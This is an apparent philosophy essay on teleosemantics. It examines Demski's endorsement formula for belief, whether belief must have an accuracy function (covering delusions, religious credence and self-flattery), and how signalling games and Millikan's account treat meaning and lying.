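P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p.

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula requires that if Alice learned that Bob's probability for X was p, her own probability for X would also become p. The quotation marks show that Alice treats Bob's having this probability as an event in her picture of the world. She may at first see only some state of Bob's brain, and she needs a translation to treat that state as a probability for X.

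Demski's example is the toss of a coin. Alice and Bob both begin with a probability of 1/2 for heads. Bob then looks at the coin, and Alice knows that he has looked but not what he saw. Suppose that he misreads a coin one time in a hundred, and that after looking he gives a probability of 0.99 to whatever he thinks he saw. If Alice learns that his probability for heads is 0.99, then by Bayes' theorem hers becomes

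(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99,

so she endorses his belief. If she translated the same state as a probability for tails, the formula would fail, since her probability for tails would be 0.01 and not 0.99. The formula therefore helps to determine what Bob's state is about. The relation also runs in one direction only, because Bob will not return to 1/2 on learning that this is Alice's probability. Mutual information, by contrast, is the same in both directions.

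The formula is quite demanding about confidence. If Bob misread one coin in ten but was still 99 per cent confident each time, Alice's probability would become 0.9, so she would not endorse his belief. Yet he would plainly still have a belief about the coin, even though it was overconfident.

The formula is also too easy to satisfy. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of fire when she sees smoke and a 1 per cent chance when she doesn't. She can translate smoke as "probability 0.9 of fire" and clear air as "probability 0.01". Both translations satisfy the formula, and a similar translation exists for anything that correlates with anything else. But smoke has no beliefs about fire, so the formula does not distinguish belief from correlation unless something restricts which translations are allowed. Demski says that the relation depends on a translation but does not specify how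 to choose one. The gas also satisfies the formula trivially, because Alice is already certain that 1 + 1 = 2 and would be just as certain after reading it in the gas.

Demski extends the idea from beliefs to choices, which brings it closer to optimization. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy any choice she learned he had made, were she pursuing that goal herself. This is his formal version of the intentional stance. One reader objected that a strong chess player would not copy a weaker player's moves, and another that children are agents even though adults do most things better. Demski answers by judging the weaker agent from the position of an observer with less knowledge or computing power.

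Demski also wanted to rank agents by how much Alice trusts them. Alice endorses Carol given Bob if, after learning what both chose, she would still follow Carol. He expected this relation to be transitive, meaning that if Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dave, Carol ranks above Dave. He had not checked this, and a commenter found a counterexample.

In the example, Alice wants to match a hidden fair coin. There are three experts, whom the commenter calls X, Y and Z:

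- Y looks at the coin and gives the right answer except in 1/4 of cases.
- Z does the same but fails in only 1/100 of cases.
- X plays 1 if Z has failed and 0 otherwise.

This example assumes that Y and Z fail independently. If Alice sees the choices of X and Y, she follows Y, because X's choice carries no information about the coin unless she knows what Z chose. If she sees the choices of Y and Z, she follows Z, because even when they disagree, the chance that Z is right is (0.99 × 0.25) / (0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75), or about 97 per cent. So Z ranks above Y, and Y ranks above X. But if she sees the choices of X and Z, then in one case in a hundred X plays 1, and she learns that Z is wrong and does the opposite of what Z did. Z therefore does not rank above X, so the relation is not transitive.

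The commenter gives a similar example for beliefs. Y and Z each fail in 1/4 of cases, and another expert, A, combines their answers. A gives heads a probability of 1/2 when they disagree. The commenter puts this probability at 15/16 when they agree on heads, but the correct figure is 9/10, because they are both right in 9/16 of all cases and both wrong in 1/16. With this correction the example works. Alice prefers A to Y, and Y to X, but if Y and Z agree and X reveals that Z has failed, she knows that both are wrong and rejects A's answer.

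The failure of transitivity is a problem for a ranking of agents by trustworthiness, but not for the basic formula. It arises because X knows something about Z and nothing about the coin. Demski wondered whether a different measure might avoid the failure, and the commenter suspected that such examples will exist whenever experts can carry information about one another.

### Whether meaning then depends on an observer

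All these proposals refer in some way to an observer. Endorsement depends on Alice's probabilities. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Wentworth also measures this length relative to background knowledge, so two observers who know different things may disagree about what an object is optimized for.

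The choice of machine matters least for complicated things. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, however large the data are. That could easily change the result for five characters in a gas, but it is unlikely to matter for a human brain. Background knowledge can make a larger difference. But Steve points out that once the machine and the knowledge are specified, whether an argmax shortens the description is a fact, even if nobody has noticed it. Similarly, a train has different speeds relative to the platform and to another train, but passengers don't decide either speed.

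This kind of relativity is harmless if the aim is to say when it is useful to treat something as a believer, since usefulness is always relative to someone's situation. Demski's formal account has roughly this aim. Diacoumis wants content to be a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's stance, and he suspects that Demski doesn't require this.

The relativity is more serious for a theory of original intentionality. If Bob's states are about the coin only because Alice would endorse them, we must still explain why Alice's states are about anything, which restarts the regress of map-readers. Treating P1 as a mathematical object rather than an actual person's beliefs avoids the regress, but there are endlessly many such objects, and almost any state of almost anything will satisfy the formula relative to one of them. Someone who only wants to predict Swampman can use their own probabilities and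 treat him as a believer from his first second. But showing that he was a believer before anyone took an interest in him requires a reason to prefer one set of probabilities to all the others, which Demski's formula does not provide.

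## When a representation counts as a belief

Someone can believe, hope or imagine that it will rain. These states have the same content, so an account of how a state comes to be about rain is not enough to distinguish them. Demski thinks teleosemantics can distinguish them. In a comment on his 2023 post, he called it "a purported definition of belief" and wrote that a state "isn't a belief if it's not trying to accurately reflect something".

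"Trying" here means having a function. A state is a belief only if selection or some other process of adjustment gave the state, or the mechanism that produced it, the function of accurately reflecting something. Another commenter had suggested that the theory is about how usefulness constrains beliefs. Demski answered that the usefulness of accuracy explains why beliefs are so common, but isn't part of what makes them beliefs.

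He apparently takes the condition to be sufficient as well as necessary, because he adds that a process that optimized only for accuracy, with no larger goal, would still produce beliefs. Taken literally, this makes a town map a belief, since a cartographer adjusted it to fit the streets. The definition therefore needs to require at least that the state belong to the believer, as a brain state does. Even then, it would include a state in the early visual system whose function is to match the edges of objects, though many philosophers reserve "belief" for states that a creature can use in reasoning. The necessary condition is more interesting, because it may exclude states that people ordinarily call beliefs.

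### Fixing content and making a belief

One can accept that function fixes a belief's content and still deny that a belief needs the function of being accurate. On Papineau's account, the belief that there is food in the fridge is true under the condition that ensures that the actions it guides succeed. This account explains the belief's content by the satisfaction of desires, and doesn't require the belief to have the function of matching what is in the fridge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* counts Papineau among philosophers who deny that belief aims at truth beyond its practical and causal roles.

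Millikan (1995) writes in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that "what makes a representation descriptive is not its function". Her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet has the function of helping her satisfy desires, such as the desire to stay dry, and draw correct inferences, such as whether Susan has returned the umbrella. The belief can do these things in the normal way only if the umbrella is there. So accuracy is a condition for the belief to perform its function, not the function itself. But she also writes that when the whole system works properly, the mechanisms that form beliefs produce true ones. Her view is therefore compatible with Demski's definition if accuracy is the function of the mechanism, and probably incompatible with it if accuracy has to be the function of each belief.

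One can also accept that function makes a state a belief without accepting that function fixes the state's content. In *Delusions as malfunctioning beliefs* (2013), the philosopher Kengo Miyazono proposes that a state is a belief if and only if it has the function of playing the causal role typical of beliefs. This condition doesn't determine which proposition the person believes, so one could combine it with a purely causal theory of content. It is also broader than Demski's condition. It doesn't single out accuracy, because the typical role of a belief includes guiding behaviour as well as responding to evidence.

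### Belief and desire

Elizabeth Anscombe suggested in 1957 that the same list of groceries could serve as a shopping list or as a record of what someone has bought. When the list and the groceries don't match, the mistake is in the groceries if it is a shopping list and in the list if it is a record. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs are like the record and have a mind-to-world direction of fit, while desires are like the shopping list and have a world-to-mind direction.

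When a list and the contents of a bag differ, the difference alone doesn't put either at fault, so fault needs explaining. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains it by the functions of a representation's producer and consumer. A belief's producer has the function of making a state that matches some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own work when that state of affairs obtains. A desire's producer has the function of making a state that guides the consumer, whose function is to make the world match that state. If Millikan believes that the umbrella is in the closet and it isn't, something has gone wrong in the production of her belief or in the conditions for producing it. If she wants it to be there and it isn't, the systems that act on her desires haven't succeeded yet.

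This account has to allow for desires that no one can satisfy, such as the desire to square the circle. Millikan replies that most desires may go unsatisfied and some can't be satisfied, but the systems that make and use desires proliferated because they sometimes brought about what people wanted. This is plausible for the whole system, but it is a weaker explanation of why a particular desire that can't be satisfied has the function of producing its own fulfilment.

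Some states that lead to action may not represent a goal. Ward (2026) argues that a directive state is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and isn't tied to one particular behaviour. A state that leads an animal to water by whatever route is open could pass this test, but one that merely triggers a fixed movement would fail. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive representations much more sparingly.

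### States that face both ways

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call has the function of bringing the chicks to the food, so it is directive and means something like "come here and eat". But it can do this only if there is food there, so it is also descriptive and means something like "there is food here". Millikan calls representations that are both directive and descriptive "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces in two directions.

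A pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a belief joined to a desire. If a chick formed a belief about where the food was, it would need to find a relevant desire and combine the two in a practical inference before it moved. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to running, and that where the chicks go varies to match where the food is. She therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later than these double-sided states. A creature needs more equipment to store a fact it has no present use for, or to represent a goal it doesn't yet know how to pursue.

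Millikan thinks people have such states too. Suppose someone intends to visit the dentist on Tuesday. The intention directs them to go, and it also represents that they will be there, so they know not to arrange lunch for that hour. Millikan argues that it would be wasteful for evolution to duplicate this representation in a separate belief. The intention's descriptive and directive contents are the same, unlike those of the hen's call. Millikan suggests that people also understand social roles in this way, so that a new teacher's thought about "what teachers do" both predicts and prescribes behavior.

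Demski's definition isn't clear about these states. The state that the call produces in a chick has the function of fitting the location of the food, so it meets his condition and counts as a belief. For Millikan, the chick has something simpler, because a belief is a state dedicated to facts. The difference matters little as long as one says which sense of "belief" one is using, but in Demski's sense a great many animals have beliefs.

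Artiga raises a more serious difficulty in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. He argues that if teleosemanticists treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, their core principles commit them to treating every representation that way. If he is right, desires also have descriptive content, and Demski's condition may no longer separate them from beliefs. A defender of pushmi-pullyu representations can reply that we need them to explain how animals adjust to their surroundings without inference, whatever theory of content is correct. But that reply defends the category while weakening Millikan's theory, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to use that theory to define belief.

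### Supposing and imagining

A detective supposes that the butler did it, in order to see what would follow. The content of her supposition is true or false, and she reasons from it much as she would from a belief. Several philosophers conclude that suppositions and imaginings have the same direction of fit as beliefs, and therefore that direction of fit can't distinguish beliefs from these other states.

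The functional account gives a better answer. The detective supposes that the butler did it because this helps her inquiry, and she keeps the supposition as long as it helps. If the butler is innocent, her supposition is false but hasn't failed at anything, whereas a belief that he did it would have failed. The false supposition may even have helped her by leading to a contradiction. Likewise, someone who imagines black snow has made no mistake.

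Supposition also shows why the theory must distinguish content from belief. The detective's supposition is about the butler because she has a concept of him, and a teleosemanticist can say that this concept has the function of keeping track of him. But the supposition as a whole doesn't have the function of matching what he did.

### Whether belief aims at truth

In 1973, Bernard Williams coined the slogan that belief aims at truth, and philosophers have since disagreed about what it means. David Velleman holds that believing a proposition means accepting it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. The person may consciously intend this, or a cognitive system may regulate the acceptance automatically. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen gives priority to the intention. He holds that a state formed without any intention counts as a belief because it tends to promote the aim someone would have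 when deliberately forming a belief.

Demski's definition is closest to what Velleman says about automatic regulation. A teleosemanticist can't begin with an intention to accept only truths, because that intention is already about something. They therefore have to reverse Steglich-Petersen's order of explanation, starting with mechanisms that have the function of accuracy and treating deliberate inquiry as a late and sophisticated product of them.

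Starting with mechanisms also helps with an objection by David Owens. Someone who guesses the answer to a quiz question aims at the truth, but a guess isn't a belief. The guesser can weigh the truth against other goals, such as the size of the prize, and can decide when to stop thinking and answer. By contrast, a large reward for believing that today isn't sunny gives someone a reason to try to believe it, but doesn't enter into their deliberation about whether it is sunny. Owens concludes that believing doesn't involve intentionally aiming at the truth. This argument doesn't apply to functions, since no reward changes what a visual system is for. Guesses are still a difficulty for anyone who thinks an accuracy function is sufficient for belief, unless they add, as Nishi Shah and Velleman do, that a guess is an act and a belief is a state.

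When people deliberate about whether to believe something, they consider only whether it is true, but their wishes can influence what they believe when they aren't deliberating. Shah objects instead that an aim weak enough to permit wishful thinking is too weak to explain why deliberation excludes everything except evidence. Steglich-Petersen replies in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (2013) that deliberation only seems to require a strong aim, and that the debate about it rests on a false presupposition.

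Wishful thinking is compatible with belief having a function, because a mechanism may often fail to perform its function. It is harder to see how a function explains deliberation. *Explaining doxastic transparency* proposes that the biological function of belief-producing mechanisms can explain it better than any aim or norm the person follows. But a function shared by deliberate and unreflective belief can't by itself explain how they differ, so the explanation must also include what deliberation adds.

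Ralph Wedgwood takes the slogan that belief aims at truth as a metaphor for a norm. He holds that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and that this standard partly constitutes belief, as the rules of chess partly constitute chess. A teleosemanticist can agree that false beliefs fall short of a standard, so long as the standard is descriptive, like the one a deaf ear fails to meet. It is harder to derive an obligation from such a standard. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi point out that if people ought to believe a proposition whenever it is true, they ought to believe every trivial truth, as well as truths that would become false if anyone believed them, such as *it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining*.

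Gabor (2024), in *Deontic Intentionality*, nevertheless defends this rule on teleological grounds. Gabor argues that humans live by joining endlessly varied social arrangements, so there is no principled limit on the truths they might obtain or use. This is a reason to think that any truth could turn out to be useful, but it doesn't seem to show that each person ought to believe all of them.

An appeal to function may not even show that belief aims at truth. Bird (2019) also derives the aim of belief from the function of cognitive systems, but argues that the aim is knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right forms a true belief by luck. That belief fully achieves its aim if the aim is truth, but falls short on Bird's account because it isn't knowledge.

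### Belief without a function

Dispositional accounts define belief by what a person is ready to do. Someone who believes there is a pie in the pantry will go there when hungry and say so when asked. In Robert Stalnaker's version, roughly, a belief disposes a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that a creature has a belief just when the interpretation that makes best sense of its behaviour attributes that belief to it. Neither approach requires a history or an accuracy function, so either can allow that Swampman has beliefs from his first moment.

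Critics of the dispositional approach reply that people who pretend something, or accept it for practical purposes, are also disposed to act as if it were true. A barrister who accepts her client's innocence during a trial may behave in court exactly like one who believes in it. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can both look at what she does outside court. This deals with many cases, but it makes belief depend on how widely a state influences behaviour, whereas on the functional account it depends on what the state is for.

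Gabor combines the two approaches by defining belief as a "disposition, teleologically enriched". The believer is *prepared*, and not merely disposed, to produce signals whose function is to adapt other people to the fact in question. This definition suits the considered views that Gabor wants to explain, but it fits less well with creatures that do not communicate with one another.

Dispositional and functional accounts differ most clearly over a state that should guide its owner's reasoning and behaviour but doesn't. If the state has lost that influence, it is no longer a belief on a dispositional account, but on a functional account it may still be a belief that is malfunctioning.

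### False beliefs and delusions

An ordinary false belief is the easiest case. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Monothematic delusions are misfunctioning beliefs*, imagines a reader who checks an encyclopedia's credentials and then believes a sentence in it, although a printing error has dropped a "not". The belief fails to perform its function of being true. The mechanisms that formed it are not faulty, because they evolved in surroundings with few unreliable sources that looked reliable. Sullivan-Bissett calls this a *misfunction* and reserves *malfunction* for a fault in the mechanism. For example, a healthy heart misfunctions while it is in a cold box on its way to a transplant, whereas a heart with a congenital defect may malfunction.

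Miyazono (2015), in *Delusions as Harmful Malfunctioning Beliefs*, contrasts simple mistakes with the case of a man who suffers brain damage in a car accident and afterwards believes that someone has replaced his father. Suppose that he repeats this to everyone, ignores all evidence against it, and yet neither looks for his real father nor calls the police. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, set out an argument that such a state isn't a belief:

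1. Many delusions fail to play the roles that beliefs play.
2. A state must play those roles to be a belief.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

They think both premises can be disputed. On Miyazono's functional definition, the second is false, because a state with the function of a belief is a belief even if it fails to perform that function, just as a heart in cardiac arrest is still a heart. The man's state has the function of a belief but fails to perform it, because it is false and does not guide him.

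But a state that behaves so little like a belief might be something else. *On the nature, pathology, and etiology of delusions* (2022) objects that Miyazono's approach makes it difficult to confirm that delusions are beliefs. Miyazono's evidence is that the same mechanisms produce and use both delusions and ordinary beliefs. This is the right kind of evidence for his theory, but it is harder to obtain than facts about what patients say and do. In principle, damage could also be so extensive that we could no longer tell which mechanism had produced the state.

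Sullivan-Bissett agrees that delusions are beliefs but denies that the mechanisms for forming them have malfunctioned in any unusual way. People with delusions about a single theme often have very strange experiences, and she argues that intact mechanisms may produce strange beliefs in response. The disagreement bears on treatment, because a faulty mechanism is a natural target for intervention, but if its inputs are abnormal, it may be better to change the person's surroundings or their relationship to them. The disagreement doesn't affect Demski's definition, because the state has the accuracy function either way.

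### Wishes, creeds and weights

A mother whose son is missing at sea believes, against the evidence, that he is alive. If her hope has distorted a mechanism whose function is to produce true beliefs, her state still has the function of being accurate, so it counts as a belief even if he is dead and the belief is false. If he is alive, her belief is accurate by luck. But if people had a mechanism whose function was to produce comforting states whether or not they were accurate, and her state came from that mechanism, it might lack the function of being accurate. On the strict definition, it would then not be a belief, however sincerely she asserted it.

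Neil Van Leeuwen argues that much of what people call religious belief is a separate attitude, religious credence. On his account, people act on ordinary factual beliefs in every setting and revise them when the evidence contradicts them. Religious credences guide people mainly in settings such as worship, can be elaborated more freely, and express group membership. For example, a farmer might pray sincerely for rain but never consider relying on the prayer instead of irrigation. If Van Leeuwen is right, religious credence probably lacks the accuracy function, so it isn't belief in Demski's sense. Neil Levy has replied that sensitivity to setting doesn't distinguish religious beliefs from factual ones.

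A teleosemanticist can't settle this case by behaviour alone. The man with the delusion also ignores evidence and fails to act on what he says, but his state counts as a belief because these are failures of function. In religious credence as Van Leeuwen describes it, the same features are part of how the attitude normally works. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know what function the mechanisms behind religious attitudes serve, and that may differ between religions and between members of the same congregation.

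Demski's own example of a state that might not qualify is a probability that measures caring. Some supporters of updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses a policy for all situations in advance, interpret the agent's probabilities as measures of how much it cares about various scenarios. Such an agent may choose the act *a* that maximizes

Σ w(s) u(a,s),

where the sum runs over scenarios *s*, u(a,s) is how good the act's outcome is in each scenario, and w(s) is the scenario's weight. Suppose that Ann thinks rain and sunshine equally likely but cares four times as much about how things go if it rains. Her weights are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one. Ben cares equally about both scenarios but thinks that rain has a probability of 0.8. If they value the outcomes within each scenario alike, they will make the same choices.

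Someone who sees only these choices can't tell whose 0.8 is a belief. The functional definition can separate the two cases, because Ben's 0.8 has the function of fitting the weather, while in Ann's case only the 0.5 does, and the factor of four records a preference. If an agent's weights measured only how much it cared about each scenario, they would not have the function of being accurate. Demski says that they would certainly not be beliefs about the world, though they might be beliefs about how important the scenarios are. That suggestion works only if the agent could be wrong about importance. If a scenario is important only because the agent cares about it, there is no independent fact about importance for the weights to match.

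### More than one function

So far the argument has mostly assumed that the systems that produce human beliefs have a single function. In *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*, Sullivan-Bissett argues that producing true beliefs is only one of their functions. The other is to produce some beliefs because they are useful, whether or not they are close to the truth. If some false beliefs are adaptive, as several researchers have argued, selection could have favoured a system with both functions.

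The most damaging objection to the strict definition seems to be that it rules out some ordinary beliefs. Miyazono mentions a man who believes without good evidence that he is smarter than his colleagues, and who may be healthy. If a mechanism produced this state to keep up his confidence, regardless of accuracy, then the state doesn't have the function of reflecting his intelligence, and the definition implies that he doesn't believe he is smarter. But he says he is, plans his career around it and is surprised when his colleagues outdo him. Most people would rather give up the definition than deny that he believes it.

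One response is that a state can have other functions besides accuracy, as a kitchen knife can be for both cutting and display. This helps when a single mechanism makes a true belief more cheerful than the evidence warrants, since the state still has the function of tracking the facts as well as encouraging its owner. It doesn't help if the state's only function is to encourage, as may be so in the man's case.

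Another reply is to assign the two functions to different mechanisms. David Livingstone Smith has proposed that some mechanism in the mind has the function of selectively preventing accurate representation. The man's belief system would then have the function of representing his intelligence correctly. His state would still be a belief, but an inaccurate one because the other mechanism had successfully interfered. This description has some independent support, since his conviction can raise his confidence only if the rest of his mind treats it as information about his abilities, much as a forged banknote is useful only where people use real ones. But the reply requires two separate mechanisms, and Sullivan-Bissett cites Elselijn Kingma's warning that minds may not divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

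Kate Nolfi avoids the problem by giving belief a different function. On her account, belief has the function of informing decisions, as a kind of map, so that people achieve the aims of their actions. Flattering representations that help people succeed can then count as beliefs. The drawback is that accuracy no longer defines the function of belief and becomes a common means of fulfilling it.

In *Delusions & Beliefs*, Ohlhorst (2022) argues that evolutionary success isn't the same as success in finding things out, so a biological function can't explain why an adaptive false belief is still defective as a belief. He adds a second standard, on which every belief is an attempt at knowledge. The man's belief can then succeed biologically but fail as an attempt to know. This standard matches how people ordinarily assess beliefs, but Ohlhorst allows that knowledge may have no naturalistic reduction.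 If it has none, his proposal gives up the aim of explaining belief in terms of things that aren't already about anything.

The two-mechanism reply is the most promising for a teleosemanticist who wants to keep that aim, because it preserves the definition and makes a claim psychologists could investigate. If they found that a single system produces both accurate and flattering convictions, and that some of the flattering ones never had the function of tracking anything, the strict definition would wrongly exclude those convictions. It could still describe an important kind of state, but it would not cover everything people mean by "belief".

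## What words mean, and what lying does to the account

Demski means his thesis to cover both beliefs and sentences, which can also be true or false. On his account, a word, sentence or diagram means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately, whether a brain, a speaker or a community did the optimizing. Public symbols raise a difficulty, because people often choose their words for purposes other than accuracy. A teleosemanticist can deny that a state without the function of accuracy is a belief, but a lie is still a meaningful sentence.

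### Literal meaning and inference

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski gives the example of someone who notices that another person's hair is a mess and says so, just from an urge to comment on noticeable facts. The words mean that the hair is a mess because the speaker chose them to fit the hair. The listener may also infer that the speaker dislikes her, or that he considers her a close enough friend to tease. These inferences may be sound, but they aren't part of what the words mean, because he didn't choose the words to fit his feelings. The thesis thus roughly separates denotation, or literal meaning, from connotation, which here covers everything else a listener can reasonably conclude from the remark.

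The speaker could also have made the sentence true by ruffling tidy hair. Demski answers that sincere speakers choose their claims to fit the facts, and don't use all their powers to make the claims true. He thinks they would ideally choose each claim separately. In practice, people also adjust what they say to give a simple and coherent picture. This helps listeners follow, but he suspects it falls short of perfect honesty.

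The example gets more complicated if the speaker knows that the remark will hurt and makes it for that reason, because he has then chosen the words partly for their connotation. Demski responds by giving up the idea that an utterance has a single meaning. One can ask what information a listener can get from it, what the speaker wants the listener to believe, what facts the speaker was trying to represent, and what the words mean in the language.

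### Two flags

A rival account of meaning comes from game theory. In 1969 David Lewis used signalling games to explain how arbitrary signs could acquire meanings without an earlier language in which people agreed on them. Suppose a watchman on a hill can see whether the river is about to flood. He has a red flag and a blue flag, and the villagers, who can see only the flag he shows, must leave or stay. Flood and safety are equally likely. Everyone gets one point if the villagers leave before a flood or stay when there is none, and nothing otherwise.

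Two arrangements always earn the point. In one, the watchman raises a red flag for a flood and a blue one for safety, and the villagers leave when they see red. In the other, the colours are reversed. Lewis called such arrangements signalling systems. In either one, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the watchman ignored the river, the average would fall to half a point.

Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew one another's interests. Brian Skyrms showed that neither assumption is needed. In a standard model of evolution, where strategies spread according to their success, almost every starting mixture of strategies for this game evolves into one of the two signalling systems. On Skyrms's account, the information in a signal is the change it makes to the probabilities of the possible states. In the first system, the red flag raises the probability of a flood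 from 0.5 to 1.

A convention can develop only if the watchman and the villagers have a common interest. If he gained from their mistakes, he would change his signals whenever they found a pattern.

### Whether a signal can lie

Suppose that the watchman starts stealing from empty houses. He still raises the red flag before every flood, but now also raises it on one safe day in four. When the flag is red, the probability of a flood is

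(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

If the flag means what villagers who know the thief's habits can infer from it, red now means *flood with probability 0.8*. A red flag on a safe day is then not false, because the villagers already allow for such days. On this account, the thief has changed what the flag means but hasn't lied.

In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack Davis describes a child who hears someone say "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. The word might mean *dog*, with the speaker lying a fifth of the time, or *dog with probability 0.8 and tree with probability 0.2*. The signalling account supports the second answer. Demski concludes that a word's meaning can't be just what the word makes probable.

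He has another reason, which doesn't involve dishonesty. Alice says she doesn't understand why she no longer sees Cedrick, and Bob replies that Cedrick is married now. Alice can infer that Cedrick is married and that the marriage somehow prevents his visits. Bob said only the first, but his remark makes both probable, so the signalling account can't distinguish what he said from what he suggested.

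The account does better with deception, which one can define by its effect on the listener's beliefs. Davis's first attempt counts a signal as deceptive if it benefits the sender and lowers the probability that the receiver gives to the true state. He tests this on fireflies. A firefly exploring part of a forest starts with a probability of 1/3 that a mate is there, 1/6 that a predator is there, and 1/2 that nothing of interest is. Mates flash to announce themselves, and some predators have evolved to copy the flash. Once the fireflies have adapted to the mimics, a flash tells them that either a mate or a predator is present, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The predator's flash has therefore doubled the probability that the firefly gives to the truth, and no longer counts as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, describe the same difficulty and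 propose a new account of content to avoid it. (This is Peter Lewis, not David.)

A commenter on Davis's post finds a simpler solution. The flash also raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when no mate is there, and this is the error that brings the firefly closer. Deception can therefore survive even when victims know how often it happens. But a better measure of deception still wouldn't define lying, because people can deceive with true sentences and tell lies that nobody believes.

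Another commenter, replying to Demski's later work, recommended papers on lying by the economists who founded the modern study of strategic communication. The commenter said that lying seems impossible in signalling games only because the models assume common knowledge of the players' rationality and of the game itself. This means that everyone knows the available actions and everyone's preferences, knows that the others know them, and so on. Villagers who had never suspected the watchman would respond to a false alarm by becoming certain of a flood that wasn't coming. This explains how he could fool them, but not what makes the flag false rather than merely misleading.

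*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by adding a common language to the game. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is the set of states that everyone understands the message to pick out. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state that the sender believes to be actual. This definition doesn't depend on the audience's reaction, so a message can be a lie even when everyone expects it to be one.

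Sobel also proves that when the choice of message doesn't directly affect payoffs, one can relabel the messages so that every sender is lying, without changing how anyone acts in response to the facts. Suppose that the watchman shouts "safe" before every flood and "flood" on every safe day, and that the villagers understand him and act correctly. Each shout is a lie by the dictionary, yet this village does exactly as well as one with a truthful watchman. The payoffs therefore don't determine which watchman is the liar. That depends on the accepted meanings of the words, which Sobel takes for granted but a theory of meaning has to explain.

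Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional Content in Signals*, propose that a signal gets its meaning from the parts of a game where the sender and receiver have a common interest. On this view, the firefly's flash means that a mate is present because it conveys this between potential mates, so the predator's flash is false. Demski finds the proposal promising but doubts that it is right. It is hard to say what "our interests are not aligned" would mean when the speakers' interests are aligned. The proposal also fails to distinguish what Bob said from what he suggested, since he and Alice have no conflict of interest.

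*Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes a different repair, which defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states produce different signals. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao instead give what is in effect a teleosemantic account, defining a signal's functional content by the states that stabilize its use. Some firefly flashes lead to mates and others to predators, but fireflies keep approaching flashes because some lead to mates, so the content is *mate*.

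### The liar's sentence

Lies are awkward for Demski's own thesis too. In a footnote to *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he considers someone who lies by saying "the sun is green today". The speaker didn't choose these words to fit the sun, so the thesis seems to imply that they don't mean that the sun is green, though they clearly do.

One could say instead that a sentence means whatever belief the speaker is trying to produce. Demski objects that the listener's belief must have a meaning too. If it gets its meaning from what it is supposed to communicate to the listener's future self, or to other people, the explanation never ends. He isn't opposed to all circular definitions, but he suspects that this one would hardly limit what anything means. A theorist who explained beliefs by biological function could stop the regress there, but would still have trouble with a liar who doesn't expect anyone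 to believe him.

Demski answers by looking beyond the speaker to the linguistic community, whose members use language to build a shared map of the world. They correct mistakes, write dictionaries and discourage lying. For example, people confuse "imply" and "infer" often enough that either word is some evidence that the speaker meant the other. The words keep separate meanings because others keep correcting the confusion. Demski compares the community to a large agent that pools its members' interest in accurate beliefs. On this view, correcting a speaker whom everyone understood still has a purpose, because it keeps the language consistent. The liar's sentence gets its meaning from this communal process, even though the process discourages lying.

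Meaning is then always relative to some optimization process. If Demski calls a hose a "wire", he does mean a hose, because he is trying to make the word fit hoses. It is also true that "wire" doesn't mean hose, because a more powerful optimization process is working against him. Similarly, scientists use "theory" in a way many other speakers don't.

One odd consequence is that a liar who says "I am very wealthy" doesn't, in Demski's technical sense, mean that he is wealthy. His words do mean that, but only because of how other people use them. Demski accepts this departure from ordinary usage. It is easier to accept because Demski's account can still describe what the liar wants his audience to believe.

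The community has presumably never tried to make the sentence "the sun is green today" accurate, and perhaps nobody has said it before. Demski's answer must therefore apply to the words and grammar, which people use accurately in other sentences. This also helps with communities that enforce falsehoods. If everyone at a court has to call a foolish king wise, social pressure works against accuracy, but "wise" can keep its meaning if people still use it accurately about others. So policing language supports a word's meaning only when it makes people use the word more accurately.

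### Often enough

Millikan also looks beyond the individual speaker to explain what a sentence means, but her account doesn't require policing. *The Language-Thought Partnership* (Millikan 2001) compares language with animal signals that evolved together with the responses to them. Speakers keep using a word or grammatical form, and hearers keep responding to it in the same way, because this has served the purposes of both often enough. The form's stabilizing function is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it. Roughly, the function of indicative sentences, the kind people use to make statements, is to produce true beliefs in hearers.

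"Often enough" needn't mean usually. A child may go on pestering its parents for things because they very occasionally give in. Millikan says that the necessary proportion of successes depends on how much success is worth compared with the cost of failure. In a simple version for hearers, let *b* be the benefit of a true belief, *c* the cost of a false one, and *p* the proportion of statements that are true. Believing what people say then pays on average if

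pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

If a true belief helps hearers nine times as much as a false one harms them, they benefit on average from believing what they hear even when only a little over a tenth of statements are true. If a false belief harms them nine times as much as a true one helps, more than nine-tenths must be true. A language can therefore survive a good deal of lying, but how much depends on how the benefit of true beliefs compares with the harm of false ones.

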